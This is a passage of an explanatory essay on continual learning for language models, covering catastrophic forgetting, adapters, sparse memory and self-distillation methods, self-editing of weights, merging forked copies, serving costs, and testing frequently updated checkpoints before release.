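If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so training changes only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The method is popular mainly because this saves a lot of memory.

How much the model forgets depends on which weight changes remain possible. Suppose training could move the two weights only along one line. The model would learn B without harming A if the line ran in the direction (1, −1), but it would end at (3, 1) and ruin A as before if the line ran in the direction (1, 0). An adapter learns its directions from the new data, which don't favor the harmless one. It can still do less damage than full training because it can change the weights in fewer ways.

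Biderman, Portes and colleagues reported that pattern in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, either with adapters or with full training, which changes all the model's weights. In the usual low-rank settings, the adapters learned the new subject less well than full training did, but the model kept more of its other abilities. Full training also produced changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter allows, which helps explain both results. Adapters don't always prevent forgetting, however. O'Neill and colleagues used them for their twenty invented facts, and the model still lost most of those facts.

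A developer can also keep an adapter separate from the model's weights and switch it off to restore the original model, including its French. If the wholesaler's adapter runs only on the wholesaler's work, this solves forgetting completely, but other customers' copies learn nothing from that work.

Jessy Lin and colleagues tried a more selective restriction in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025). Their model has a memory layer, which is a table of about a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, much as attention does, and uses only the values that match best. A new fact therefore involves a tiny part of the table. Some of those slots also serve a great deal of other text, so Lin and colleagues train only the slots that the new lesson uses unusually often. They rank them with a formula from search engines:

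score_i = (share of the lesson's lookups that go to slot i) · log((N + 1) / (n_i + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, and n_i is the number of those batches that use slot i. Suppose N is 999. A slot that receives 4% of the lookups for the port authority's rule and is used in 9 of the batches scores 0.04 × log(100) ≈ 0.18. A slot that receives 10% of the lookups but is used in all 999 batches scores 0.1 × log(1) = 0, so training does not change it.

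"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" compared three ways of teaching a thousand trivia facts to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Training all the weights lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, by 89%, and training a low-rank adapter lowered it by 71%. The sparse method, which updates only a few slots in the model's memory layers, lowered it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This is the best result in this section for a stream of small facts. But most deployed models don't have memory layers, and the model tested was very small by the standards of 2026. It is also unclear whether a skill, such as asking a new client the right questions, would fit into a few slots as well as a fact does.

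### A model as its own teacher

The results in *RL's Razor* suggest limiting forgetting by changing the model's answers only as much as the lesson requires, without selecting particular weights. Reinforcement learning does this reasonably well but needs a reward. Self-distillation needs only the lesson. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) develops it as a way to learn from worked examples.

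Here the teacher has a worked example in its context. The student writes its own answer to a task without the example, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, added up over every token t of that answer:

Σ_t KL(student_t ‖ teacher_t)

Suppose the student is generating the number of invoices the wholesaler needs for an order delivered to two sites. It gives "one" a probability of 0.8 and "two" 0.2, while the teacher, which has the manager's correction in its context, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at that word is about 1.9, so training changes the student's prediction strongly. At the greeting, their probabilities are nearly identical, so training changes almost nothing. If the developer had instead fine-tuned the model on an invoice that the manager wrote, every word of her phrasing would have affected the weights, including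 words unrelated to the lesson.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights learned new tasks better and forgot much less with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning. With self-distillation, one model learned three skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same sequence made the earlier skills worse.

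O'Neill and colleagues got a less favorable result with their invented facts, where self-distillation preserved less than fine-tuning on varied examples did. They taught twenty lessons instead of three, used facts that contradicted what the model had already learned, and used a smaller model, any of which could have affected the result. They also gave fine-tuning unusually good material, so the gap may reflect the benefit of varied examples more than a weakness in self-distillation. The CLaaS results are more encouraging, but all the lessons there were of one kind.

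The method takes more computing than fine-tuning because the student writes a new answer to each task and the teacher scores it. It also can't teach anything that the model can't learn from its context. Lampinen and colleagues found that small models are worse at learning from context, so self-distillation may work better for larger models, including frontier models. But three skills are too few to tell how long the method protects old abilities.

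### Models that write their own study material

O'Neill and colleagues used varied examples, but a real firm supplies the port authority's rule only once, in an email. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), describes learning new knowledge from small, specialized collections of text as very inefficient. A model can help by writing more text about the same facts.

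In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write useful fine-tuning data for itself. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", which presents the information in other ways and may also specify settings such as the learning rate. SEAL fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage, without the passage in its context. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that improve the answers, which makes the model more likely to write similar ones. Zweiger told MIT News that a self-edit is like a study sheet, and that he hoped the model would learn to make one of the right length, with enough variety.

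Behrouz and colleagues later repeated the test with SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages and questions about them. Without seeing the passage, the model answered 31.9% of questions correctly before training, 33.4% after fine-tuning without self-written material, and 46.7% with SEAL. When the model trained on 200 passages in a single run, fine-tuning reached 32.0% and SEAL 43.2%. Changing the form of the training material therefore improved accuracy far more than fine-tuning alone did.

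SEAL improves how a model learns a lesson but doesn't protect earlier ones. Behrouz and colleagues cite Zweiger, Pari and colleagues on the risk that repeated self-edits will cause catastrophic forgetting. Training on the 200 passages didn't test this, because the model trained on them together and had no earlier passage to forget. Each trial self-edit also needs its own fine-tuning and test, which limits how many the developer can run. Somebody also has to supply the questions used to judge each self-edit.

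### Fast and slow memory

McClelland and colleagues' theory of the brain suggests a design with several memories that learn at different speeds. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, a Google Research post from November 2025, Behrouz and Mirrokni treat a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own rate of change. They say this could reduce catastrophic forgetting "or even completely avoid" it.

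An ordinary language model changes at only two rates, since its context changes with every token and its weights stay fixed after training. Google's Hope design puts a chain of blocks of weights after the attention layers, and each block changes at its own interval, even while the model is in use. Every C_ℓ steps, block ℓ applies the sum of the weight changes that gradient descent would have made over those steps. If one block has an interval of 1,000 steps and the next has 10,000, the first changes ten times as often. The faster block can take in a lesson from this morning's invoices while the slower block keeps what the model learned last month.

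The fast block must eventually overwrite its lessons. Behrouz and colleagues concede that passing these lessons along the chain during use only postpones forgetting, because the model's capacity stays the same. As a remedy, they propose a period of "sleep", in which the model takes in no new data. Behrouz and Mirrokni presented the idea to a wider audience in Google Research's *The sleep framework* on October 27, 2026. Sleep combines adapters, self-distillation and SEAL, all already described, and has two stages, consolidation and dreaming.

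Consolidation happens just before a fast block is due to change:

1. The software calculates the fast block's new weights but does not apply them yet.
2. It makes a student from the model. The student has the fast block's new weights, so it is about to lose whatever they overwrite. It also has a small new low-rank part, called an expert, in the next slower block. The model as it was before the change serves as the teacher.
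3. The teacher writes some text, since no outside data is available. The student trains to match the teacher's probabilities, both on that text and on text of its own. Only the new expert changes.
4. The student also practices finishing texts that the teacher began. A frozen model gives it a reward if its ending means the same as the teacher's, and it gets a further reward for using the same words. If the two endings are 20 tokens long and differ in 4 of them, this second reward is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. It drops to zero if they differ too much.
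5. The software applies the fast block's new weights, clears out the experts that earlier sleeps had added to that block, and puts the new expert into service.

The slower block should now contain whatever the fast block was about to lose. The slower block's old weights are unchanged, but the new expert can still alter the model's answers to old questions. Each sleep uses up some spare capacity. In practice, the developer builds this capacity into the model from the start and keeps it switched off until it is needed for a sleep.

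Dreaming is a form of rehearsal with synthetic data. The model writes practice texts with some material in its context. While the model writes, the software adds a randomly chosen expert to the usual ones at each layer to mix in unrelated knowledge. The software keeps the texts whose gradients suggest they would be most useful for training, plus a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a separate instance of the model on each text and rewards the texts that improve their instance, as in SEAL.

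In the most relevant experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English, one after the other, having seen neither language in training. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost most of its gains when it had to learn both. Ordinary fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting of at least one language. A version with three stages of consolidation translated nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

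On the SQuAD questions, the full system reached 48.9% with one passage and 46.2% with 200, against SEAL's 46.7% and 43.2%. The larger gap is about 29 questions out of 974, so part of it could be chance. Without dreaming, the system scored 35.7% and 36.2%, so most of its gain over fine-tuning came from the self-written texts, not from consolidation. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B rose from 73.8% to 79.2% with the full system and to 76.6% with plain self-distillation. The difference between the two methods is less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

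These results make it plausible that consolidation reduces forgetting over a few lessons in models with up to 8 billion weights, but they don't support the claim that it can avoid forgetting completely. The main experiments don't measure the model's unrelated abilities over a long series of sleeps. A developer would also have to build the chain of blocks into a model, which is a larger commitment than changing how it trains an existing one.

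### Models that edit their own weights

In November 2026, two groups reported changing a model's weights without training. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the first result on November 2 in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They let GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model at the time, read and rewrite the weights of a small reasoning model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers passed between layers) and removed that direction from two layers. According to *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), written by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google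 model that rarely repeats itself.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model do the same to itself. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice math problems and a Python workspace that blocked all gradients. The model could run code on its weights up to 200 times. It could also use 20 "passes" to read its hidden states or to compare how well it answered practice problems with and without an edit.

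One kind of edit weakens a direction u in what a layer writes:

W_new = W − α · u · uᵀ · W

With α = 0.05, a layer's output along this direction falls from, for example, 2.00 to 1.90, and its output in every other direction stays the same. In an early session, the model compared 20 finished answers with 20 that had run out of space, took the average difference between them as u, and weakened it in one layer. This raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

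Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. The software tested each proposed edit on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The first edit raised accuracy to 57.8%, which could be chance. The second session's edit reached 61.3%, and the eighth's reached 63.8%. That last edit only added 0.5 to one setting in 48 layers, which by the model's own account made them forget earlier text faster. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 33.6% to 26.1%.

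Fan and colleagues write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. This is true, but the improvements didn't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The software compared each edit only with the original model, not with the edit it would replace. If the second and eighth sessions had been swapped, the model in use would have got worse. Three edits of different quality would arrive in rising order by chance one time in six.

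The edits also didn't teach the model anything new. They made it better at finishing answers it could already work out, which is valuable but quite unlike learning the port authority's rule. Some answers got worse. Of 3,920 answers, 439 were right only with the best edit and 182 were right only without it, though random variation between runs probably accounts for some of both. Fan and colleagues tested the self-edits only on mathematics, so the effect on the model's other abilities, such as its French, is unknown.

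Another experiment overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with strong noise, and the damaged copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The repair also recovered 83% of the original accuracy on six tests with images, although the undamaged model had worked only with text. The largest weight in the damaged matrix was 1,397 times the typical one, and no other matrix had a ratio above about 162. Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly and is unlikely to leave such an obvious mark, so the same method may not undo the forgetting it causes.

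Each of the sessions with the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor, and the edited model costs no more to run than the original. The ability seems to require a fairly large model. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random noise. Models larger than the 27-billion-weight version may therefore do better, but Fan and colleagues did not test any. The Rio Times had found no independent replication by November 26.

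### The evidence side by side

The table compares what the main experiments tested. An update counts as successive only if it started from the weights the previous update produced.

| Method and source | Weights in the model | Successive updates | What the model kept | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 10 billion | 1, very large | About as much as a model trained on everything | Small, frequent updates |
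| EWC (Kirkpatrick and colleagues) | A small game-playing network | 10 games, in turn | Several games, below the level of separate networks | Language |
| Low-rank adapters (Biderman and colleagues) | 7 billion | 1 | More than after full training, but it learned less | Long sequences |
| Sparse memory (Lin and colleagues) | 1.3 billion | A stream of 1,000 facts | All but 11% of its score on general knowledge | Skills, larger models |
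| Self-distillation (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues) | 7 billion | 3 skills | The earlier skills | Longer sequences |
| Self-distillation (O'Neill and colleagues) | 4 billion | 20 facts | 27–31% of answers about earlier facts | Skills, larger models |
| SEAL (as tested by Behrouz and colleagues) | Small open models | 1, with 200 passages | Not tested | Forgetting |
| Sleep (Behrouz and colleagues) | Up to 8 billion | 2 languages | Nearly all of its translation ability | A long series of sleeps |
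| Self-editing (Fan and colleagues) | 27 billion | None | Its mathematics, which improved | Other abilities, edits on top of edits |

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these methods works over a long sequence of updates on a frontier-scale model. In the table, the largest model was never tested with one change made on top of another, and the longest sequence used one of the smallest models. Developers may have run better tests in private. The methods could also work well together, since a developer can have a model write varied examples, distill them into a sparse set of weights and replay old material at the same time. The sleep framework is an early attempt at such a combination, but its clearest test of forgetting involved only two languages, while a company that updated its model every night would make 365 updates in a year.

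## Combining the lessons of many copies

Even if a developer could teach one copy the wholesaler's invoice rules without damaging its French, only that copy would improve. Another copy has spent the same week on the builders' merchant's books, and thousands more have worked for dentists, schools and shipping agents. For every copy to benefit from what the others learned, the developer has to combine it all in one set of weights.

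The simplest way to combine what the copies learn is central training, in which every copy sends its sessions and any feedback on them to the developer, who trains a single model on all of them. In gradient averaging, this data stays with the copies, which average their gradients at every step, as in the training runs Hinton describes. In merging, each copy trains alone for days or weeks and becomes a fork, and the developer then combines the forks' weights arithmetically.

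Central training and gradient averaging produce the same model, apart from rounding, if they use the same examples at every step. They differ in how much data the copies must send. The invoicing copy handles about 100,000 tokens a day, less than a megabyte of text. A gradient for Llama 3 70B is as large as the model, 140 GB, and each copy would have to send one at every step. A developer that runs all the copies in its own data centers would therefore normally collect the text. Gradient averaging and merging make more sense when the records can't leave a customer's computers. Merging also suits a customer who wants to use its own fork in the meantime.

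### Averaging two forks

The model with two weights illustrates how a merge can go wrong. Two copies start from the weights (0, 0). Copy 1 learns that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Only its first weight has a nonzero slope, so it ends at (3, 0). Copy 2 learns that the input (1, 1) should give 5. Its two weights always have the same slope, so they rise together to (2.5, 2.5). Each copy now gives the correct output for the input it was trained on.

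| How the developer combines the lessons | Weights | Output for copy 1's input (target 3) | Output for copy 2's input (target 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two forks | (2.75, 1.25) | 2.75 | 4 |
| Sum of the two forks' changes | (5.5, 2.5) | 5.5 | 8 |
| Joint training on both lessons | (3, 2) | 3 | 5 |

The weights (3, 2) solve both tasks, but neither averaging the copies' changes nor adding them produces those weights. Copy 2's training data didn't indicate that the first weight should account for 3 of the total of 5, so copy 2 split the increase evenly. Averaging halves the increase in the second weight because only copy 2 made it. Adding the changes counts the increase in the first weight twice, since both copies raised it.

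Gradient averaging avoids this because each copy recomputes its slopes at the shared weights after every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first averaged step leads to (0.4, 0.25). Two forks that each took one step and then merged would reach the same point, since (0.3, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) average to (0.4, 0.25). The problem arises when the forks take further steps separately before merging.

A compromise is to merge in rounds. After each merge, every copy starts from the merged weights and trains alone for a while before the next merge. In the example, the weights after a second round are (3.125, 1.5). After ten rounds they are about (3.05, 1.87), and the outputs are 3.05 and 4.92. This procedure is called federated averaging, and phone keyboards use it to learn from people's typing.

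A single average works less well as the number of copies grows. If N copies learn unrelated lessons, and each lesson changes weights that the others leave alone, the average divides every change by N. If one lesson raises a weight by 2.00, the average raises it by 1.00 with two copies, 0.20 with ten and 0.002 with a thousand. Part of a change may be enough to make a language model prefer the right word, but a thousandth of it rarely will be. Adding the changes would preserve unrelated lessons in full. But if a thousand copies have all learned the same lesson, the sum applies it a thousand times, whereas the average applies it once. Real copies learn a mixture of shared and unrelated lessons, so no single scaling factor suits every lesson.

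### Task arithmetic and TIES

In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues made the scale adjustable, in a method called task arithmetic:

w_merged = w_0 + λ · Σ_i (w_i − w_0)

Here w_0 is the weights all the forks started from, w_i is the weights of fork i, and λ is the scale. With N forks, λ = 1/N gives the average and λ = 1 gives the sum. The developer can try several values and keep the best.

A later method, TIES, handles forks that change the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose four forks change a weight by +0.30, +0.10, −0.20 and +0.01. TIES drops the last change because it is too small to matter. The remaining increases total 0.40 and the decrease 0.20, so TIES keeps only the increases and averages them, which gives +0.20. A plain average of all four would have given about +0.05. For the two forks in the table, TIES gives weights of (2.75, 2.5), because it doesn't count copy 1's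 zero change to the second weight. The outputs are 2.75 and 5.25, which is better than either the average or the sum. But TIES discards changes in the outweighed direction, so if the −0.20 was part of the port authority's rule, the merged model loses that part.

### Merging more forks

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, tested both methods, along with plain averaging and a variant of TIES, on Google's PaLM-2 models with 1 to 64 billion weights. They trained one fork for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarizing texts or identifying their topics, and merged two to eight forks at a time. On each task, they divided the merged model's performance by that of the fork trained for it, so a score of 1 means the merged model did as well as the specialized fork.

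When forks of a model with 8 billion weights were merged by task arithmetic, the score fell from 0.66 with two forks to 0.39 with eight. When the forks came from a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. The second result is more relevant here because deployed assistants have all been trained to follow instructions. Larger models generally lost less, and for the largest, the choice of merging method made little difference. On kinds of task that none of the forks had trained on, a merger of eight large instruction-trained forks even did better than one model trained on all eight tasks together.

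More recent results are less favorable. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took 64 public adapters for Mistral 7B and merged them in 25 random groups of eight. In two thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score. Only one group stayed within 10% of the separate adapters' scores. They also trained forks of several models on eight standard language tests. The table shows results on five of these tests for Qwen 2.5 7B, with all eight forks merged by plain averaging.

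| Task | Specialized fork | Average of eight forks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this review positive? | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Is this sentence grammatical? | 86.1% | 82.5% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| Do these two questions ask the same thing? | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| Does this sentence follow, given what the pronoun refers to? | 78.9% | 19.7% |

The merged model did worse on the last task than guessing, which would get about half the answers right. Forgetting the task would only have reduced it to guessing, so it was either following a wrong rule or answering in the wrong form.

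The damage depended much more on which tasks were in the group than on the merging method. Disagreements between the forks' weight changes, which TIES was designed to resolve, barely predicted the damage. Differences in how the forks represented the same input in their hidden states predicted it better. If two forks place a sentence far apart, a merged model cannot place it close to both. This resembles the finding in *RL's Razor* that shifts in a model's answers predict forgetting better than changes in its weights do. Larger size didn't clearly help. The average loss for Qwen 2.5 was 13.7% with 3 billion weights, 17.4% with 7 billion and 19.0% with 14 billion, but the loss varied so much between tasks that these differences mean little. Yadav and colleagues saw their best results at 64 billion, so the benefit of size may appear only in larger models.

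Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They made 10,866 merged models, mostly from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using forks trained on nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming. The average loss fell with every fork they added:

average loss ≈ floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of forks, A sets how much adding more can help, and b is a small correction. Five forks typically gave more than 85% of the improvement from nine, and six gave more than 90%.

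The results are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Cao and colleagues checked whether each fork's own skill survived. Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged scores over random selections of forks and, in their main test, over all nine subjects, including those that no fork in the selection had studied. Adding a chemistry fork improves the chemistry score and so raises the average, even if the algebra fork's contribution shrinks.

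Their mathematics also suggests that a very large merger would preserve what the forks have in common. As the number of forks grows, the merged change approaches the mean of all the forks' changes, and the term that comes from their differences shrinks. Preserving what is shared helps with a general skill such as reasoning through a science problem. These forks probably had a lot in common, since another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written all the solutions they trained on. But the port authority's rule, which one fork in thousands has learned, would average out.

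In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested forks that, like customers' forks, were not designed to fit together. They collected 12 public versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights, merged between 2 and 12 at a time, and ran 16 general benchmarks. With task arithmetic, the merged model slowly improved as they added forks and eventually outscored the original model and every fork. The gain was generally less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the original model, but Hitit and colleagues applied only a tenth of the change it produced, which would have kept it close whatever the forks contained. General benchmarks also don't measure whether a merged model kept each fork's special skill.

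In *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the benefit of combining more adapters leveled off early. The study used two methods that search for a good mixture by testing many candidates. With one, accuracy on common-sense questions was 64.5% with two adapters, 70.4% with four, 71.1% with six and 69.9% with ten. The rise from two to four is clear, but the later differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Combining adapters for related subjects could also raise scores. On a physics test, Gemma 2 2B scored 50.6 with a single adapter and 56.7 with merged physics, chemistry and biology adapters. Adding finance and medicine adapters lowered the score to 55.2.

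A developer who lets each fork learn its job thoroughly before merging may also end up with a worse shared model than one who merges early. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that forks trained on language tasks for 2,048 steps reached 81.9% accuracy on their own tasks, compared with 78.2% for forks trained for 256 steps. But merging the longer-trained forks produced models at least 2.4 percentage points less accurate than merging the shorter-trained ones, whatever the merging method. Frequent merging, however, brings the procedure closer to gradient averaging, which requires more communication.

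### Separate users and working robots

All of these forks learned from prepared datasets. A test of the claim about deployed copies would give them separate jobs, let them learn from live work for weeks, combine them, and check whether each copy's lessons had reached the others. Nobody seems to have published such a test for language models.

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) comes closest to combining the lessons of many copies. It adapts agents to individual users through their interactions, then tries to combine those agents into one. On average, 69.3% of the users' expertise reflected guidelines that their whole community shared, and the rest was personal. On writing tasks, a single model trained on all the users' data scored 3.5 points higher than the unadapted agent on personal criteria but 4.7 points lower on shared criteria. Merging the weights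 of separately adapted models raised the personal score by 3.2 points and left the shared score unchanged. On the other tasks, both approaches gained just over 3 points overall.

Merging did about as well as pooled training, or better, which one would not have expected from the two-weight example. This is encouraging, although the gains are small and effective merging is an open challenge, according to the paper. The paper also describes using a language model to combine the users' notes into one text, which is similar to the shared notes that Tablan and colleagues tested.

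*In-Cell Learning* (2026) shows why it is hard to keep lessons from interfering with each other. It divides invented facts among several forks of a model with 1.7 billion weights, then merges the forks. One attempt restricted each fork to changes that would not respond to the other forks' inputs. The forks then recalled only 7% of their own facts, because all the facts followed the same sentence template and every fork needed the same directions. Invoice rules from different firms would look similarly alike.

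Robots provide better evidence from live work. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots whose experience trains one shared control model while they work, partly with help from people who step in to correct them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) studies fleets of up to 96 robots without expert corrections. It keeps the time per robot fixed to measure how the shared model changes as the fleet grows, and it credits earlier projects with establishing that robots working in parallel can improve a shared model. These systems resemble what people imagine for office work, with many machines doing real tasks and sharing one set of weights. But they pool the experience centrally, so they don't show that merging works. Success is also easier to define for robots than for office work, because dropping a cup counts as a failure in any kitchen.

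Models can also pool experience without central coordination. In *Sharing is Caring* (2025), computers in a network exchange their models' attempts at problems, and each computer chooses which attempts to train its own model on. Because the computers share text rather than weights, the models don't have to start out the same. The method requires problems whose answers a program can check, and each computer ends up with a different model.

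### Distilling many forks into one

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes an idea from the researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do specialized jobs and return what they learned to a central model, which would absorb it through distillation in large batches.

Distillation can succeed where averaging fails. In the two-weight example, fork 1 outputs 3 for the input (1, 0), and fork 2 outputs 5 for (1, 1). A student trained on both outputs reaches the weights (3, 2). But if the developer runs fork 1 on (1, 1), it outputs 3 instead of 5. The student should therefore learn from each fork only on the work that fork was trained to do, so the developer needs examples of that work or has to get the fork to generate some. This means the customer's records may have to leave the building after all. Distillation also takes far more computing than a merge, because the student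 has to train on material from every fork.

Distilling a fork has an advantage over training on the raw records because the fork has already learned from them. For example, it may have learned from months of corrections which invoices were wrong, and it can pass on what it learned as probabilities for every word. However, when O'Neill and colleagues used self-distillation to teach a model facts one after another, it forgot most of them. Training on all the forks' lessons together should cause less forgetting than adding them one by one, but Millidge's idea came up in conversation, and nobody has reported testing it with thousands of forks.

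In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel acknowledges that pooling forks back into the main model may be harder than updating one user's weights. The merging experiments support this. He also says the problem will be solved in time, but gives no argument for it. If developers could get the records, they might not have to solve it, because they could train the main model on them centrally, without forks.

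### What each extra copy adds

Patel also expects diminishing returns when many copies do the same job. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn anything important that the others had missed. He suggests that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of copies.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rarity of the lessons. If a copy has a probability p of encountering a lesson in a given month, the chance that at least one of n copies encounters it is

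1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one copy in a thousand encounters a particular lesson each month, a thousand copies have a 63% chance of finding it within the month and two thousand have an 86% chance. Another million copies could add at most 14 percentage points. If only one copy in a million encounters the lesson each month, a thousand copies have a 0.1% chance of finding it and a million have a 63% chance. The returns to adding copies therefore diminish slowly if a job has many such rare lessons. If the number of different lessons found grew with the square root of the number of copies, which is one possible power law, a million copies would find about 32 times as many as a thousand.

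Most rare lessons are worth little, because hardly any other copy will need them. In a fleet of a million, a one-in-a-million lesson comes up about once a month, which is often enough to matter for a dangerous drug combination but not for an invoice footer. Patel's argument is therefore convincing for routine work but weaker for medicine or research, where a single unusual case can be very valuable.

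It also assumes that one encounter is enough to learn a lesson. With current training methods, a copy may need hundreds of similar cases to learn from results alone, so the second thousand consultants could still help with lessons that the first thousand had seen too rarely. Merging is worst at preserving rare lessons, which are the ones that would justify having so many copies. If only one copy in a million learns something valuable, a single average would reduce that copy's change to a millionth of its size.

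### The cost of separate forks

A developer could avoid combining what the copies learn by giving each customer its own fork of the model. In the same Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that this would be too expensive for small customers.

To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights from memory and multiplies by them. One reading can serve many sessions at once, so servers group sessions into batches and produce one new token for each. The two operations take roughly this long:

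reading time = N_total / M

computing time = B · N_active / C

B is the number of sessions in the batch, and M and C are the speeds at which the hardware reads and multiplies. N_total counts all the weights, and N_active counts those the model uses for any one token, which in a model like DeepSeek V3 is only a fraction of the total. If the batch is too small, the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights. The two times are equal when

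B = (C / M) · (N_total / N_active)

Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, derived this in *Reiner Pope*, a blackboard lecture for Patel's podcast. He puts C / M at around 300 for most graphics processors. Patel's flashcards on the lecture give the other ratio as 8 for DeepSeek V3, so the batch is 300 × 8 = 2,400 sessions. That may be too low, because Pope also describes the model as having 37 billion active weights out of about 700 billion, a ratio of 19, which would require about 5,700 sessions.

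Sessions that use different weights can't share one read of the weights. If the wholesaler's fork handles one session at a time, the chip reads billions of weights to produce a single token. Patel estimates that this could be more than a hundred times less efficient than batching, and the formula supports his estimate. Although a lone session needs only the active weights, reading them takes about 300 times as long as multiplying by them. The calculation leaves out the key-value cache, which the chip has to read separately for every session regardless of batch size, so the efficiency gap is smaller for long sessions. The wholesaler couldn't fill the batches for its fork, though a bank with thousands of employees and agents could fill them for its own.

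Low-rank adapters make separate versions much cheaper to run, as Patel notes, because customers' sessions can share one reading of the original weights. If each adapter is 1/128 the size of the matrix it modifies, as in the earlier rank-16 example, reading 128 customers' adapters takes about as long as reading that matrix. The wholesaler could afford its own adapter, but other customers still wouldn't get what its version learned.

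### Lessons that should not be pooled

Some lessons that one copy learns shouldn't be shared with the others. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. The answer depends partly on how her laboratory prepares its slides. A model that learned to read her laboratory's slides could get worse at reading slides from another.

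Contradictory lessons are easier to handle when the training data shows where each one applies. If a model receives the same input for a double delivery at either firm, but the target is two invoices for the wholesaler and one for the builders' merchant, its best compromise is 1.5. If the first input is always 1 and a second input is 1 for the wholesaler and 0 for the merchant, the weights (1, 1) give the right number for each firm. Central training can find these weights because it uses both firms' records. For a fork that works only for the wholesaler, the second input is always 1, so nothing in its training shows that the rule applies only to that firm.

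Weight changes can reveal what is in the records even if the records stay at the wholesaler's office. When copy 2 started from (0, 0), its slopes were −5 and −5. Because each slope is proportional to that weight's input, anyone who saw these two numbers would know that the inputs were equal. Combining many examples makes such details harder to infer but doesn't guarantee that they stay private.

Averaging forks filters out some private details. In a merger of a thousand forks, a habit that every fork has learned survives in full, while one firm's prices shrink to a thousandth of their original effect. But a useful discovery that only one copy has made, such as a rounding error in a tax program that every firm uses, shrinks just as much, so somebody has to separate such discoveries from private details before pooling. The port authority's rule could stay in a note or an adapter, while more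 general habits could go into the shared model. The developer would need a person or a model to make that choice for every lesson from every customer, and mistakes could leak a price list or waste a discovery.

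## Checking and releasing a model that keeps changing

A new checkpoint trained on the lessons the developer chose to pool will go to every customer, along with any mistakes in it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Suppose an update to a service of that size adds a fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000. If each user has one conversation a week, the fault will occur about 5,000 times a week. A developer who read 10,000 test conversations before the release would have about a 10% chance of seeing it at all.

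A shared fault is also harder to notice than scattered ones. If a hundred clerks each misread a new tax rule in their own way, an auditor can notice the problem by comparing their invoices. A hundred copies of a model with the same weights tend to misread the rule in the same way, so comparing their invoices is less likely to reveal the mistake.

### Five stages of a release

A careful developer would freeze a candidate, test its old abilities and safety behavior, try it on a small part of the traffic, and keep the previous checkpoint in case they have to withdraw the new one.

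Freezing a candidate ensures that the tests apply to the weights customers will get, but it delays release. If testing takes a week and training produces a new candidate every night, about seven candidates are in testing at any time, and customers use a model that is at least a week behind. Because each candidate starts from the one before, if Monday's fails, the developer has to discard or repair the six that came after it.

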